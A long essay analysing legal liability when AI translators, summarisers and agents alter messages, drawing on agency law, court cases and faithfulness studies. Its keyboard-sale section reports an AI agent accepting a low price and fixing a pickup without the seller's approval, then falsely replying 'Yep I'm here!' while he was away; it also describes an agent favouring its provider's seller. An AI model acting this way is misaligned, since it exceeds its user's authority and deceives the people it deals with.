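Electronic-contracting statutes link a machine's output to the person who uses the machine, but they leave most of the consequences to older law, which classifies go-betweens by how much they decide. A tool decides nothing, so its output is its user's own act. A messenger carries another person's words without choosing them. An interpreter chooses words in another language that keep the original meaning. An agent, in the legal sense, acts for someone else, called the principal, and may choose the terms of a deal within limits the principal sets.

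A program that turns €21 into €20 could plausibly fall into any of these categories, and the Lisbon seller's position depends on which one a court picks.

### The chair offer in each category

Courts have treated computers as tools for decades. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a lapsed car policy after the driver had an accident. A federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers direct. If the seller's translator is a tool, the wrong price is like a typing error, and the buyer can rely on it unless it looked wrong.

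German law draws an unusually sharp line between a messenger and an agent. The messenger delivers the sender's declaration, while the agent makes a declaration of their own that takes effect for the principal. The classification depends on how the go-between appears to the receiver. Section 120 of the Civil Code covers messengers and lets a sender cancel a garbled declaration, though the sender must then pay for the harm. Most German writers don't apply it to a messenger who changes the message on purpose. They treat that messenger like an agent who acted without authority, so the sender isn't bound in the first place.

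A receiver can have a messenger too, such as a secretary who takes calls. Once the secretary has heard the message correctly, the receiver bears the risk of any later garbling. A translator built into the buyer's email program looks a lot like that secretary.

| If the seller's translator is | A court would ask | Likely result for the €20 offer |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Should the buyer have suspected the price? | A contract at €20 |
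| A messenger | Did it deliver the seller's own words? | No contract under the English telegraph rule; in Germany, a contract the seller can cancel by paying €150 |
| An interpreter | Can the seller prove that the translation was wrong? | The English text counts as the seller's unless the seller proves the error |
| An agent | Did the seller let the buyer think it could set prices? | A contract at €20 if so |

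### What an agent can do to its principal

Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do. It includes implied authority, meaning whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has to send a document by overnight mail and may choose the courier because the principal didn't name one. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

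Apparent authority protects people who deal with the agent. It arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. If the chair seller introduces an employee as its sales manager, the buyer can hold the seller to the price the manager quotes, even if the seller privately told the manager not to go below €21. The buyer couldn't hold the seller to a price of €2, because nobody would reasonably believe the manager had permission to sell at that price.

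An agent who exceeds both actual and apparent authority generally does not bind the principal. But the agent implicitly promised the buyer that the authority existed, and so owes the buyer compensation, which can include the value of the lost bargain. If the agent had only apparent authority, the principal has to honour the deal and can claim the loss from the agent. Either way, someone has a claim against the agent. When a program takes the agent's place, that claim is worth nothing unless a court allows it against the provider, so the loss otherwise stays with the principal or the buyer.

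The principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The North Carolina court held that Leigh did this when he ordered his brokers to sell the cotton. The principal must know the important facts and must accept the whole deal or none of it. A chair seller whose agent agreed to €20 ratifies that price by shipping without complaint only if it knows the price when it ships.

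### Can a program be an agent?

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, an AI relay can't be an agent. Agency begins when both sides consent, and only a person can consent. A comment on section 1.04 describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer could have anticipated the fault. The comment limits this description to programs "at present", so the drafters seem to have expected that somebody might revisit it.

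Some scholars would apply agency rules anyway. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that treating programs as agents would be fairer to users. A user would then be responsible for what the program had actual or apparent authority to do, not for everything unexpected it did.

Riedl and Desai are more cautious. They use agency law as a guide to what AI agents should do, but warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent, since a program doesn't agree to serve anyone and isn't deterred by penalties. They see a close parallel, though, between implied authority and the familiar computer science problem that nobody can write down every limit on a task in advance. One of their examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. A person sent to buy eggs would probably have understood that there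 was a price limit.

The shopper pays the grocer under either approach. If the bot is a tool, the order is the shopper's own. If it is an agent, the shopper is still bound because the grocer saw an ordinary order from a customer's account and had no reason to doubt it. Where the other side should have noticed that something was wrong, agency law releases the user for lack of apparent authority, and the law of mistake usually does too. Chopra and White's approach would therefore help users mainly in cases where the older rules already do.

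The choice matters much more for the provider. Even if a program cannot be a legal agent, the company that provides it can be. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 ruling in which a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. If Meta were the legal agent of a Muse user, it would owe that user loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach their duty. A tool's manufacturer owes the user no duty of loyalty, so the user of a faulty tool needs some other claim against the manufacturer.

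Businesses have occasionally tried to avoid liability by arguing that their AI is a separate agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, and any court should, because accepting it would leave the customer with a claim against a piece of software.

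### What did the machine know?

A receiver can't hold the sender to an error that the receiver knew about, so it matters whose knowledge counts as the receiver's. Under the agency-law rule of imputed knowledge, what an agent knows generally counts as the principal's knowledge if it is relevant to the agent's work, whether or not the agent passes it on. Without this rule, a buyer could avoid being treated as knowing what a letter says by having an employee read it.

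If an AI inbox summary omits the words "subject to stock", the buyer is still bound by that reservation because the full email arrived. The result would be the same if the program were treated as the buyer's agent, because its knowledge of the reservation would count as the buyer's.

Knowledge is harder to attribute when no person has read anything. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A fault cut a cryptocurrency exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's trading program switched to a fallback price set for such an event and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew of it. The majority reasoned that the program could only do what its programmer had written, so they asked what he had known between writing it and the trades. They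 found that he hadn't set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's test doesn't transfer well to a language model. No programmer at OpenAI decided how a Dot should respond to an offer of chairs at €2, so asking what the programmers knew about chairs doesn't help. Mance's question can be answered, because a reasonable buyer would have seen the mistake at once. UNCITRAL's guide to its 2024 model law takes much the same approach.

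Under one exception to imputed knowledge, an agent's knowledge doesn't count as the principal's if the agent owes someone else a duty to keep it secret. This would matter if the seller and the buyer both used Muse, because Meta's servers might hold both the seller's lowest acceptable price and the system bargaining for the buyer. The buyer shouldn't be treated as knowing that price, and Meta shouldn't let the buyer's agent see it.

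### An interpreter's words as the speaker's own

Interpreters are the closest human equivalent of a translation program. Courts have mostly considered them in criminal trials, because of the rule against hearsay, which limits the use of out-of-court statements as evidence. If a police officer testifies about what a suspect said through an interpreter, the officer is repeating the interpreter's words, so the defence can object that the interpreter should testify instead.

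In *Commonwealth v. Vose* (1892), the highest court of Massachusetts held that people who choose to talk through an interpreter assume that the interpreter is trustworthy, which makes the interpreter's language "presumptively their own". The court regarded the interpreter as the joint agent of both speakers unless the evidence pointed to another relationship. A listener could therefore repeat the interpreted words in court as the original speaker's own.

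A federal appeals court turned the presumption into a test a century later. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), an undercover drug agent had negotiated with the defendant through an interpreter who did not testify. The court said judges should consider which side supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how qualified the interpreter was, and whether the parties' later conduct was consistent with the translation. It allowed the evidence, but the defendant's appeal was harder to win because she had not objected at trial.

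The chair sale shows how these factors might apply outside criminal law. The seller supplied the translator, which counts against the seller. A translation program has no obvious motive to change a price, and its skill can be measured. But the seller then sent an invoice at €21, which suggests that the translation was wrong, because a seller who had offered chairs at €20 would be unlikely to bill €21.

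Another federal appeals court has moved away from the rule, at least for prosecutions. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), an officer at Miami airport questioned a traveller through a telephone interpreter. The court held that the English statements were the interpreter's own, so the defendant had a constitutional right to cross-examine the interpreter. It still upheld the conviction because the trial judge's error had not been obvious at the time. That reasoning is difficult to apply to software, which nobody can cross-examine. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the court that decided *Nazemian* held that a location marker generated by Google Earth was not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements made by people. The remaining question was whether the program was reliable.

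All these decisions concern what a jury may hear. They don't settle whether a trader has to honour a mistranslated price, and the word "presumptively" means a party can still prove that the interpreter got it wrong. But the reasoning in *Vose* is relevant to who bears the loss. Two people who knowingly share an interpreter have both accepted some risk of error. That describes a translated video call better than the idea that one of them "chose the means", but it doesn't describe a buyer who doesn't know that the seller's email was translated.

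The best-known American decision on machine translation concerns consent to a police search. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, and found about 14 pounds of drugs. The program translated one version of the question as something closer to "Can I find the car?" The judge was not persuaded that the driver had understood, and excluded the drugs from evidence. He also thought it unreasonable for the trooper to rely on the program when better ways of translating were available.

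The trooper chose the translator, and the error counted against his side, much as it would have under Emery's choice-of-means rule. But the prosecution has to prove that a driver freely agreed to a search, while a chair buyer only has to show what the seller's message reasonably appeared to mean. Translation software has also improved enormously since 2018. Still, a positive answer to a mistranslated question is weak evidence of agreement, and a buyer whose own translator changed the meaning of the seller's question could make the same argument.

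### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, listed a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026 and let Muse deal with the buyers. He gave his building's address as the pickup location. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he also chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages so Muse could reply without asking him each time.

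Muse agreed to what Robb called a lowball price and arranged a visit. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, takes these times from a message that Muse sent to Robb late that night. Muse's account of its own errors is not ideal evidence, but EconoTimes reports that *The Guardian* reviewed messages from the exchange and also put the wait at about 20 minutes.

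Ontario law would probably govern any real dispute, but its rules on authority are similar enough to the American rules that the American ones are adequate for analyzing what Muse did.

| What Muse did | Had Robb authorised it? | How it looked to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about the keyboard | Yes | Normal |
| Gave out the address | Probably, though he didn't realise it | Normal for a pickup |
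| Accepted a low price and fixed a visit | Doubtful | Robb had agreed |
| Told the buyer that Robb was there | No, and it was false | Robb was there |

Sharing the address alarmed people, but it is the easiest part to defend as authorised. Robb says Muse never asked for permission to share it, according to Arntz (2026) in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*. When he went through the activity with Meta, however, he learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. A human assistant with a pickup address and instructions to answer buyers would reasonably give it to a buyer who was coming to collect. Since the spring, Marketplace sellers had also had a simpler feature, separate from Muse, that sends automatic replies using a listing's price and pickup location (Meta, 2026).

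The price is more doubtful. Ortutay reported that Meta had advertised Muse's ability to negotiate, and a user who switches it on can expect it to do so. But Robb had asked Muse to handle inquiries, and he expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Most human assistants would have phoned first. Arntz rightly distinguishes permission to reply automatically from permission to commit the user to a meeting.

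Robb's private expectations would have helped him little against the buyer, who saw an acceptance from Robb's own account. Apparent authority fits awkwardly because it concerns people who know they are dealing with an agent, and this buyer presumably thought he was talking to Robb. Riedl and Desai discuss a disclosure problem in which the other side doesn't know that a principal exists, but on Marketplace the buyer could see the principal and not the agent. The Restatement's view of programs handles this more easily, because it treats the replies as Robb's own once he had switched on a system that replied in his name.

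Muse's reply "Yep I'm here!" is different, since no permission could have made it true. It isn't a mistransmission either, because Robb never wrote a message for Muse to garble. Robb could still have been liable for it, because a principal can be liable for an agent's false statement if the agent appeared to be speaking for them on the subject. But the reply caused very little of the loss, since the buyer had already made the trip and waited 12 minutes, and it kept him there for at most another 11. The journey was wasted because Muse had arranged a visit without telling Robb.

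Muse then apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered another day. This could not ratify the sale, because only the principal can do that, and only if he knows what happened. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. Robb and the buyer later made amends, according to Sataua. If Robb had then sold the keyboard at the agreed price, he would have ratified the deal.

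In Meta's first response, David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote that earlier investigations of similar reports had "consistently" found Muse following direct instructions and asking properly for permission. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Robb's screenshots could not show, at that stage, whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. After the review, Singleton reported "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta will make the permission prompt clearer.

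The finding about privacy controls is believable, but it means only that the software stayed within its settings. Whether Robb had authorised a sale at that price depends on what his instructions reasonably meant, and a button marked "Allow Always" is poor evidence of that. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the general point that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not under what legal authority. The finding also doesn't explain why Muse told a man standing outside an empty apartment that the seller was home.

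### Summaries and paraphrases

Muse did several jobs for Robb in one evening. It was close to a messenger when it passed on the address, but it was doing an agent's work when it settled the price. A court should therefore ask what the system was doing when it produced the disputed words, because it gains little by choosing one label for the whole product.

That works less well for a summary or a paraphrase. The user has asked the system to carry a message, as a messenger would, but the system has to choose the words. A court can check a messenger's work against the original text and an agent's work against its instructions, but a summary needs both checks. Every summary would fail if the court compared it only with the original, because summaries leave things out. If the court treated the summary as an agent's work, one that changed €21 to €20 might bind the sender on the theory that the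 system had authority to write the offer.

An AI relay is most like an interpreter, who can choose the wording but not change the terms. But professional interpreters' codes of conduct generally forbid omissions, and a summary has to leave things out. A court can fill this gap with the idea of implied authority, even if it regards the program as a tool, by asking what the user's instruction reasonably allowed. "Shorten this" allows the system to drop a greeting or a repeated paragraph but not "subject to stock", because no sensible assistant would think a seller wanted to give up a condition just to shorten a message.

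Instructions about tone are harder to judge. Suppose a seller writes "Pay by Friday or we cancel", asks for something friendlier, and gets "It would be lovely to have payment by Friday". The system softened the message as asked, but it went too far, because a careful assistant would have kept the warning. Whether it exceeded its authority is a matter between the seller and whoever is responsible for the system. The customer saw only a polite reminder and can't be expected to guess that the seller had threatened to cancel.

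How the program is classified often doesn't matter once the sender has approved the message. A seller who reads the program's friendlier draft and sends it has adopted its words. Approval means much less when the seller can't read the text. A seller who knows no English and presses "send" on an English translation has trusted the translator but has not agreed to the particular English words.

Who bears the loss from a faulty summary can also depend on who asked for it. Suppose a program shortens the chair offer, gets the price right at €21, and drops "subject to stock". The seller has only 600 of the 1,000 chairs in the warehouse, and the market price has risen to €25, so the other 400 cost €1,600 more than the contract price. If the seller ran the program before sending the offer, the buyer received an offer without the condition and can probably insist on all 1,000 chairs, so the seller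 bears the loss. If the buyer's inbox produced the summary, the buyer received the full offer, and the seller, who never asked for a summary, can still rely on the condition, so the buyer bears the loss.

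## How often do AI systems change what a message means?

How much a seller should spend on checking a translated offer depends on how often the translator gets it wrong. Researchers have measured error rates for translation, summaries and repeated editing, mostly on news stories, scientific papers and office documents, which are not much like offers and acceptances. The rates vary widely, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers define errors differently.

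### Measuring faithfulness

A text is faithful if it preserves the meaning of its source, whether or not the source is true. For example, an accurate translation of a false invoice is faithful.

An entailment check uses a model to classify each statement in the new text as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neither. If the Lisbon seller wrote €21 and the English version has €20, the check should report a contradiction. The check is weaker at detecting omissions, because the source may still support every statement that remains. For example, an offer of 1,000 chairs at €21 "subject to stock" supports "The seller is offering 1,000 chairs at €21" fairly well. Testing whether the new text supports each statement in the source would catch the missing condition, but it would also flag every detail that was properly left out of a summary.

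In a question-and-answer comparison, a program writes questions about the source, such as "What does each chair cost?", and answers them once from each text. Different answers suggest an error. This catches a wrong price easily, but it catches a lost condition only if one of the questions is about conditions. Developers can also use both methods to train a model or to check a message before it is sent.

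Researchers judge these automatic methods against human readers. In one common scheme, Error Span Annotation, a bilingual reader highlights each error, marks it minor or major, and gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less useful. A more elaborate scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, sorts the errors into categories and calculates the score from the errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) calculates this score as five points for each major error plus one for each minor error, so a lower score is better.

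### One wrong digit in 10,000 facts

Suppose two programs translate the chair offer. The first gets every term right but writes clumsy English, with six minor errors, so its translation scores 6. The second writes perfect English but misstates the price as €20, which is one major error, so its translation scores 5 and ranks as the better one.

Averaging over many messages makes the wrong price even harder to notice. If 500 offers each contain 20 facts, a translator that gets one price wrong still preserves 99.99% of the 10,000 facts, but the seller bound by that price loses €1,000. A trader needs to know the share of messages with at least one material change, which the average doesn't show.

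In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) designed their scores to detect changes in meaning rather than wording. Their program for recipes compares ingredients, quantities and steps separately. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kilograms for 200 grams doesn't affect it. General-purpose measures of similarity, including grading by GPT 5.4, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these tailored scores.

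### Translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition for translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems and 30 language pairs, about half of which had human evaluation. The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts and divided them into passages of about 100 words. The table gives the average number of errors annotators marked per passage for some of the pairs.

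| Translation | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| English to Italian | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| English to Russian | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| English to Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Czech to German | 2.0 | 1.8 |

These averages include weak translation systems, so the best ones do better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest overall. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because different people marked each language and they worked at different speeds. The Ukrainian annotators spent about 23 seconds on a passage, and the Italian ones about 100.

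Annotators find many more translation errors when they take more time. Popov and colleagues asked 13 professional translators, working without time pressure, to mark errors in English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition. The set contained 497 passages of roughly 35 words, each with seven translations by top-rated systems and one by a human. The professionals typically spent over six minutes on each translation and found an average of 4.66 errors, 1.74 of them major. The competition's own annotators had spent about half a minute on each and found an average of 0.65 errors, 0.22 of them major.

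The marking scheme explains little of this gap. Popov and colleagues also had a second group, with proven English but no translation degree, apply the competition's scheme, and that group found 3.34 errors per passage. Across all the counts, the highest number of major errors is eight times the lowest, for translations of the same texts. In a lawsuit, a provider and a customer could each cite a credible figure that supports their case.

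The human translation also had many errors. Under the five-to-one formula, the professionals' marks gave it 9.38 error points, against 9.27 for Claude 3.5 and 8.21 for the best system, Dubformer. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may already be more accurate than human translators, though less fluent. In the 2025 competition, human translations made the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. So it is hard to call a seller careless merely for using a machine. The Kansas judge who faulted a trooper in 2018 for relying on Google Translate could point to better methods, but a human translator is no longer obviously better for a routine offer between major languages.

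Neither set of figures shows how often prices were wrong. Error Span Annotation doesn't categorise errors, and the categories that Popov and colleagues use, such as mistranslation and omission, don't separate numbers or negations from other mistakes. The 2025 competition also avoided contracts and medical records because the organisers wanted texts that annotators without specialist knowledge could judge. In additional tests, the organisers found that even the best systems still had trouble with specialised terminology, which could be a problem when translating a warranty.

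Automatic scoring is not yet good enough to replace careful readers, though it would make testing thousands of contracts cheap. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, compared automatic rankings with human scores for eight translations of each English passage, using about 200 passages for Chinese and about 200 for Russian. The standard metrics picked the best translation little more often than chance, which is one time in eight. GPT-5.4, comparing the translations in pairs, picked the best about a fifth of the time in Chinese and over a third of the time in Russian. In roughly one pair in six, its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the translations.

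Part of the problem is that the human scores are inconsistent. Kocmi and colleagues found that agreement between their annotators was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, where 1 is perfect agreement. No automatic measure could closely match scores that vary this much. For its 2026 competition, WMT planned to have people compare systems' translations directly. That should better distinguish systems of similar quality, but a seller can't learn from a ranking how often the winning system gets a price wrong.

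### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can change the meaning of a text by dropping the limits on its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity or other limit on who the result applied to, turning a past result into a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation. They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it contained a broad conclusion of this kind and the original did not.

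One abstract reported that dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The table shows how often the newer models overgeneralised when summarising 100 medical abstracts, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

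| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, helped more. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at a typical setting of 0.7.

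Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for a professional journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, and the gap might have been smaller if press officers had written the human summaries.

This standard is strict, since a change of tense alone can count as an error. But tense can matter a lot in a sale. "The chairs held 150 kilograms in our tests" reports a result, while "The chairs hold 150 kilograms" sounds like a promise about every chair, and a buyer whose chair collapses may try to enforce it. The models are also old now, as the newest dates from early 2025. Their successors may do better, although most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested did worse than the older ones.

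### Apple's false headlines

The best-known errors in AI summaries appeared on people's phones in late 2024, after Apple introduced a feature that condenses several alerts from one app into a line or two. One summary of BBC News alerts, which 9to5Mac reproduces, began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) notes another summary, "Netanyahu arrested", which changed the meaning of a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant by leaving out the warrant.

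Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to switch the feature off, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). More false alerts followed, including one that Luke Littler had won a world darts final he had not yet played and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*, which also describes both alerts. Apple also put the remaining summaries in italics to distinguish them from original alerts, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It’s Just Turning Them Off* (2025).

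The BBC had sent correct alerts, and the error arose on the receivers' phones. Under most of the rules for messages that go wrong after arrival, the BBC would not have been responsible for the false version. Its reputation suffered anyway, because the summaries carried its logo. Receivers could tap on a summary to see the original alerts, but people use summaries to avoid reading the originals.

A handful of embarrassing examples isn't enough to work out an error rate. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier test of chatbots' news summaries, in which the share of misrepresentations ranged from 15% for OpenAI's GPT models to 34% for Google's Gemini. Those models were much larger than the one on Apple's phones, which Willison understood to be a small model running on the device.

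### A hundred translations of one accident

A message may pass through several AI intermediaries. A seller's program might translate an offer, the buyer's inbox might summarise it, and the buyer's agent might act on the summary. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how errors build up by having models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 150 short documents from each of three collections.

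One document was a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two rounds, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth it had received $50,000 in compensation. After 100 rounds, the compensation went to a small car.

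The number 50,000 appeared in every version, so a program that only looked for the right digits would have passed them all, even though what it referred to had changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. Similarly, the Lisbon seller could find "21" in the English text and still not know that €21 had become the price of a pair of chairs.

Mohamed and colleagues broke each text into individual facts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check whether the original supported each one. Llama lost very little accuracy when translating through French, but on the news stories its accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai. Accuracy was lowest in chains that used several languages and models, where only 5% to 8% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds of at least three translations each.

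The effect of mixing models varied by language. When Llama and Mistral shared the work, as two traders' agents from different companies might, the results in French were slightly worse than either model's own. In Thai, they were better than Mistral's but worse than Llama's. A poor agent on the other side can therefore lose the meaning of a message even if the trader's own agent is excellent.

Setting the temperature close to zero helped accuracy, which dipped in the first two rounds but then held steady. Detailed instructions not to add, omit or modify anything also preserved more of the meaning, whereas asking for accuracy made summaries worse. This is probably because a translator can follow "omit nothing" literally, while a summariser has to omit something and a general request for accuracy doesn't specify what.

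Traders would not translate an offer through Thai a hundred times, and models of this size are far weaker than the leading ones. Only the damage in the first few rounds applies to ordinary business. Llama turned a fact about the car's value into an upper limit in just two rounds.

### Edits that fail all at once

Laban and colleagues tested much stronger models on office work. They assembled 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and computer code, and gave them to 19 models. Each task had a reverse. A model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was an error. The researchers defined a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points out of 100 in the document's score after a task and its reverse.

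| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Critical failure within 2 edits | Critical failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

The three models lost about a quarter of the content on average after 20 edits. In many rounds they returned the document almost intact, then seriously damaged it in a single round. These critical failures account for about 80% of the total loss. A user who finds the first few results perfect has therefore learned rather little about the next one.

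Some documents and tasks seem to be much riskier than others. If every pair of edits had carried the same 13.9% risk, about 78% of GPT 5.4's runs would have had a critical failure by the end, but only 55% did. Laban and colleagues found that models did worse at splitting, merging and sorting material into categories than at making local changes, and that most models handled Python code almost perfectly. A firm that knew which of its messages were risky could focus its checks on them.

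The kind of error also matters, because some errors are easier to notice than others. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. A receiver may notice that a paragraph is missing from a contract, but a contract with a wrong figure still looks complete.

Short business emails should fare better than these documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), against 59.9 on documents ten times as long. It scored slightly lower on the main test, at 68.3, when it had tools to read and write files and run code, as a personal agent can, although the researchers used only a basic set-up. But models have improved quickly. GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7 on the main test. GPT 5.4 came out only 16 months later, and today's models are newer still.

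This evidence is only a rough guide to how well a personal agent would follow a seller's instructions in a negotiation, because restoring a document is a different task from keeping to a minimum price of €21 over ten emails. In both tasks, though, every later step builds on any mistake made earlier.

### Who gets the blame?

When a message goes wrong, the people involved may not blame whoever the law holds responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Hohenstein and Jung found the reverse in 2020, when they compared ordinary chats with chats in which AI suggested the replies. When a conversation went badly, people assigned the AI some of the blame they would otherwise have placed on the other person.

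*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. It reports two studies with 399 people in all. In the first, participants imagined that a friend, John, had sent them a message either apologising or blaming them after an event they had organised together went badly. Some also saw a note that AI had helped with parts of the message. Those who saw the note took the apology as weaker evidence that John was warm and the accusation as weaker evidence that he was cold. People seem to think AI-assisted messages reveal less about the sender.

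That could soften a dispute between traders who want to keep doing business, because a buyer may be more willing to forgive a seller whose software got the price wrong. It could also hurt a seller who sincerely threatens to cancel, if the customer takes the threat less seriously because AI helped write it. But John's messages contained no errors, and participants were judging his character, not deciding who should pay for a loss.

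Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked about payment more directly. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in imaginary cases of accidental harm, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again.

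One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell, although it had deployed the AI. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user.

That figure includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, which is reasonable if the company isn't automatically answerable for its AI. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or the user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. Even a small shift can be expensive, because under contributory negligence, the strictest American rule, a victim with any share of the fault recovers nothing.

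None of the four cases involved a garbled message. The results matter more for negligence claims than for contract disputes, which courts don't settle by dividing fault into percentages. If the Leeds buyer sued over its wasted €150, it would be the victim and the Lisbon seller would be the user. A jury that thought the translator was mainly to blame might put part of that blame on the buyer and seller, and the provider would pay for less than its program's share of the error.

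## Can the loss be recovered from the AI company, or shifted by contract?

Either trader can try to recover a loss from a garbled message from the AI provider. The provider's terms of service usually leave the Lisbon seller very little to claim. The Leeds buyer never agreed to those terms, but it also has no contract with the provider, so it will struggle to recover a purely financial loss.

### What the provider promised

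A claim for breach of contract requires a broken promise, and AI providers seldom promise accuracy. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals, the service was provided "as is" and users had to check its output before sharing it. A seller who can't read English can't check output in English. The terms also excluded lost profits and capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the previous year. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240, even after proving that OpenAI was at fault.

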